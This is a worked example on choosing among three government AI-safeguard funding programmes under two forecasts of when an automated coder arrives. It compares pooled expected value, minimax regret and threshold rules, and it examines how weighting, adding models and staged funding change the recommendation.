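A government wants safeguards in place before the automated coder arrives, and Models A and B give it two forecasts of the arrival date. It can afford one of three programmes. The quick one gives 40 points of protection from the start of 2028. The thorough one gives 100 points, but only from 2035. The staged one gives 25 points from 2028 and 70 from 2035. Protection counts only if it is ready before the automated coder arrives, so the table shows the points multiplied by the chance that they are ready in time.

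| Programme | Model A | Model B | Pool with equal weights | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 27.7 | 39.3 | 33.5 | 50.1 |
| Thorough | 0.1 | 89.4 | 44.8 | 27.5 |
| Staged | 17.3 | 64.8 | 41.1 | 24.6 |

The thorough programme does best in the pooled forecast, but the separate forecasts show that it gives almost no protection if Model A is right. A government that insists on at least 15 points under both models would reject it, and the staged programme has the higher average of the two that remain.

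The staged programme is also the choice based on the last column, because it has the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between a programme's score and the best score available under the same model.

The recommendations differ because the pooled calculation gives Model A a weight of exactly one half and treats every point of protection as equally valuable, while the other two rules do neither. Merging the distributions did not cause the disagreement. The third column is the average of the first two, so an analyst who kept the forecasts separate and then weighted the scores equally would also choose the thorough programme.

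Changing either assumption can remove the conflict. The staged programme comes out best under the pooled forecast if Model A gets between 59 and 71 per cent of the weight, and the quick one comes out best above that. The staged programme also comes out best with equal weights if the government values protection by the square root of the points, so that 100 points are worth only twice as much as 25. Officials who prefer the staged programme should say whether they give Model A more weight or think the first points of protection matter most. If they prefer it because having no protection would be disastrous, they can include that in the values and still use one distribution.

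Rules that avoid weights have their own weakness, which is that adding one model can change the result, however implausible that model is. Suppose a third model is added in which the automated coder arrives in 2060. Under that model, every programme is ready in time and the staged one scores 30 points less than the thorough one, so the staged programme's largest regret rises to 30. The thorough programme's largest regret is now the smallest. Deciding which models belong on the list is therefore a crude form of weighting, in which a model counts fully or not at all. The requirement of 15 points under every model can still be met after this addition, but adding a model in which the automated coder arrives in 2027 would make it impossible to meet.

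The government can also fund the programme in stages, leaving later funding uncommitted for now. If the automated coder has not arrived by the start of 2031, equal starting weights become 14 per cent for Model A and 86 per cent for Model B. The government could then put more money into the thorough safeguards.
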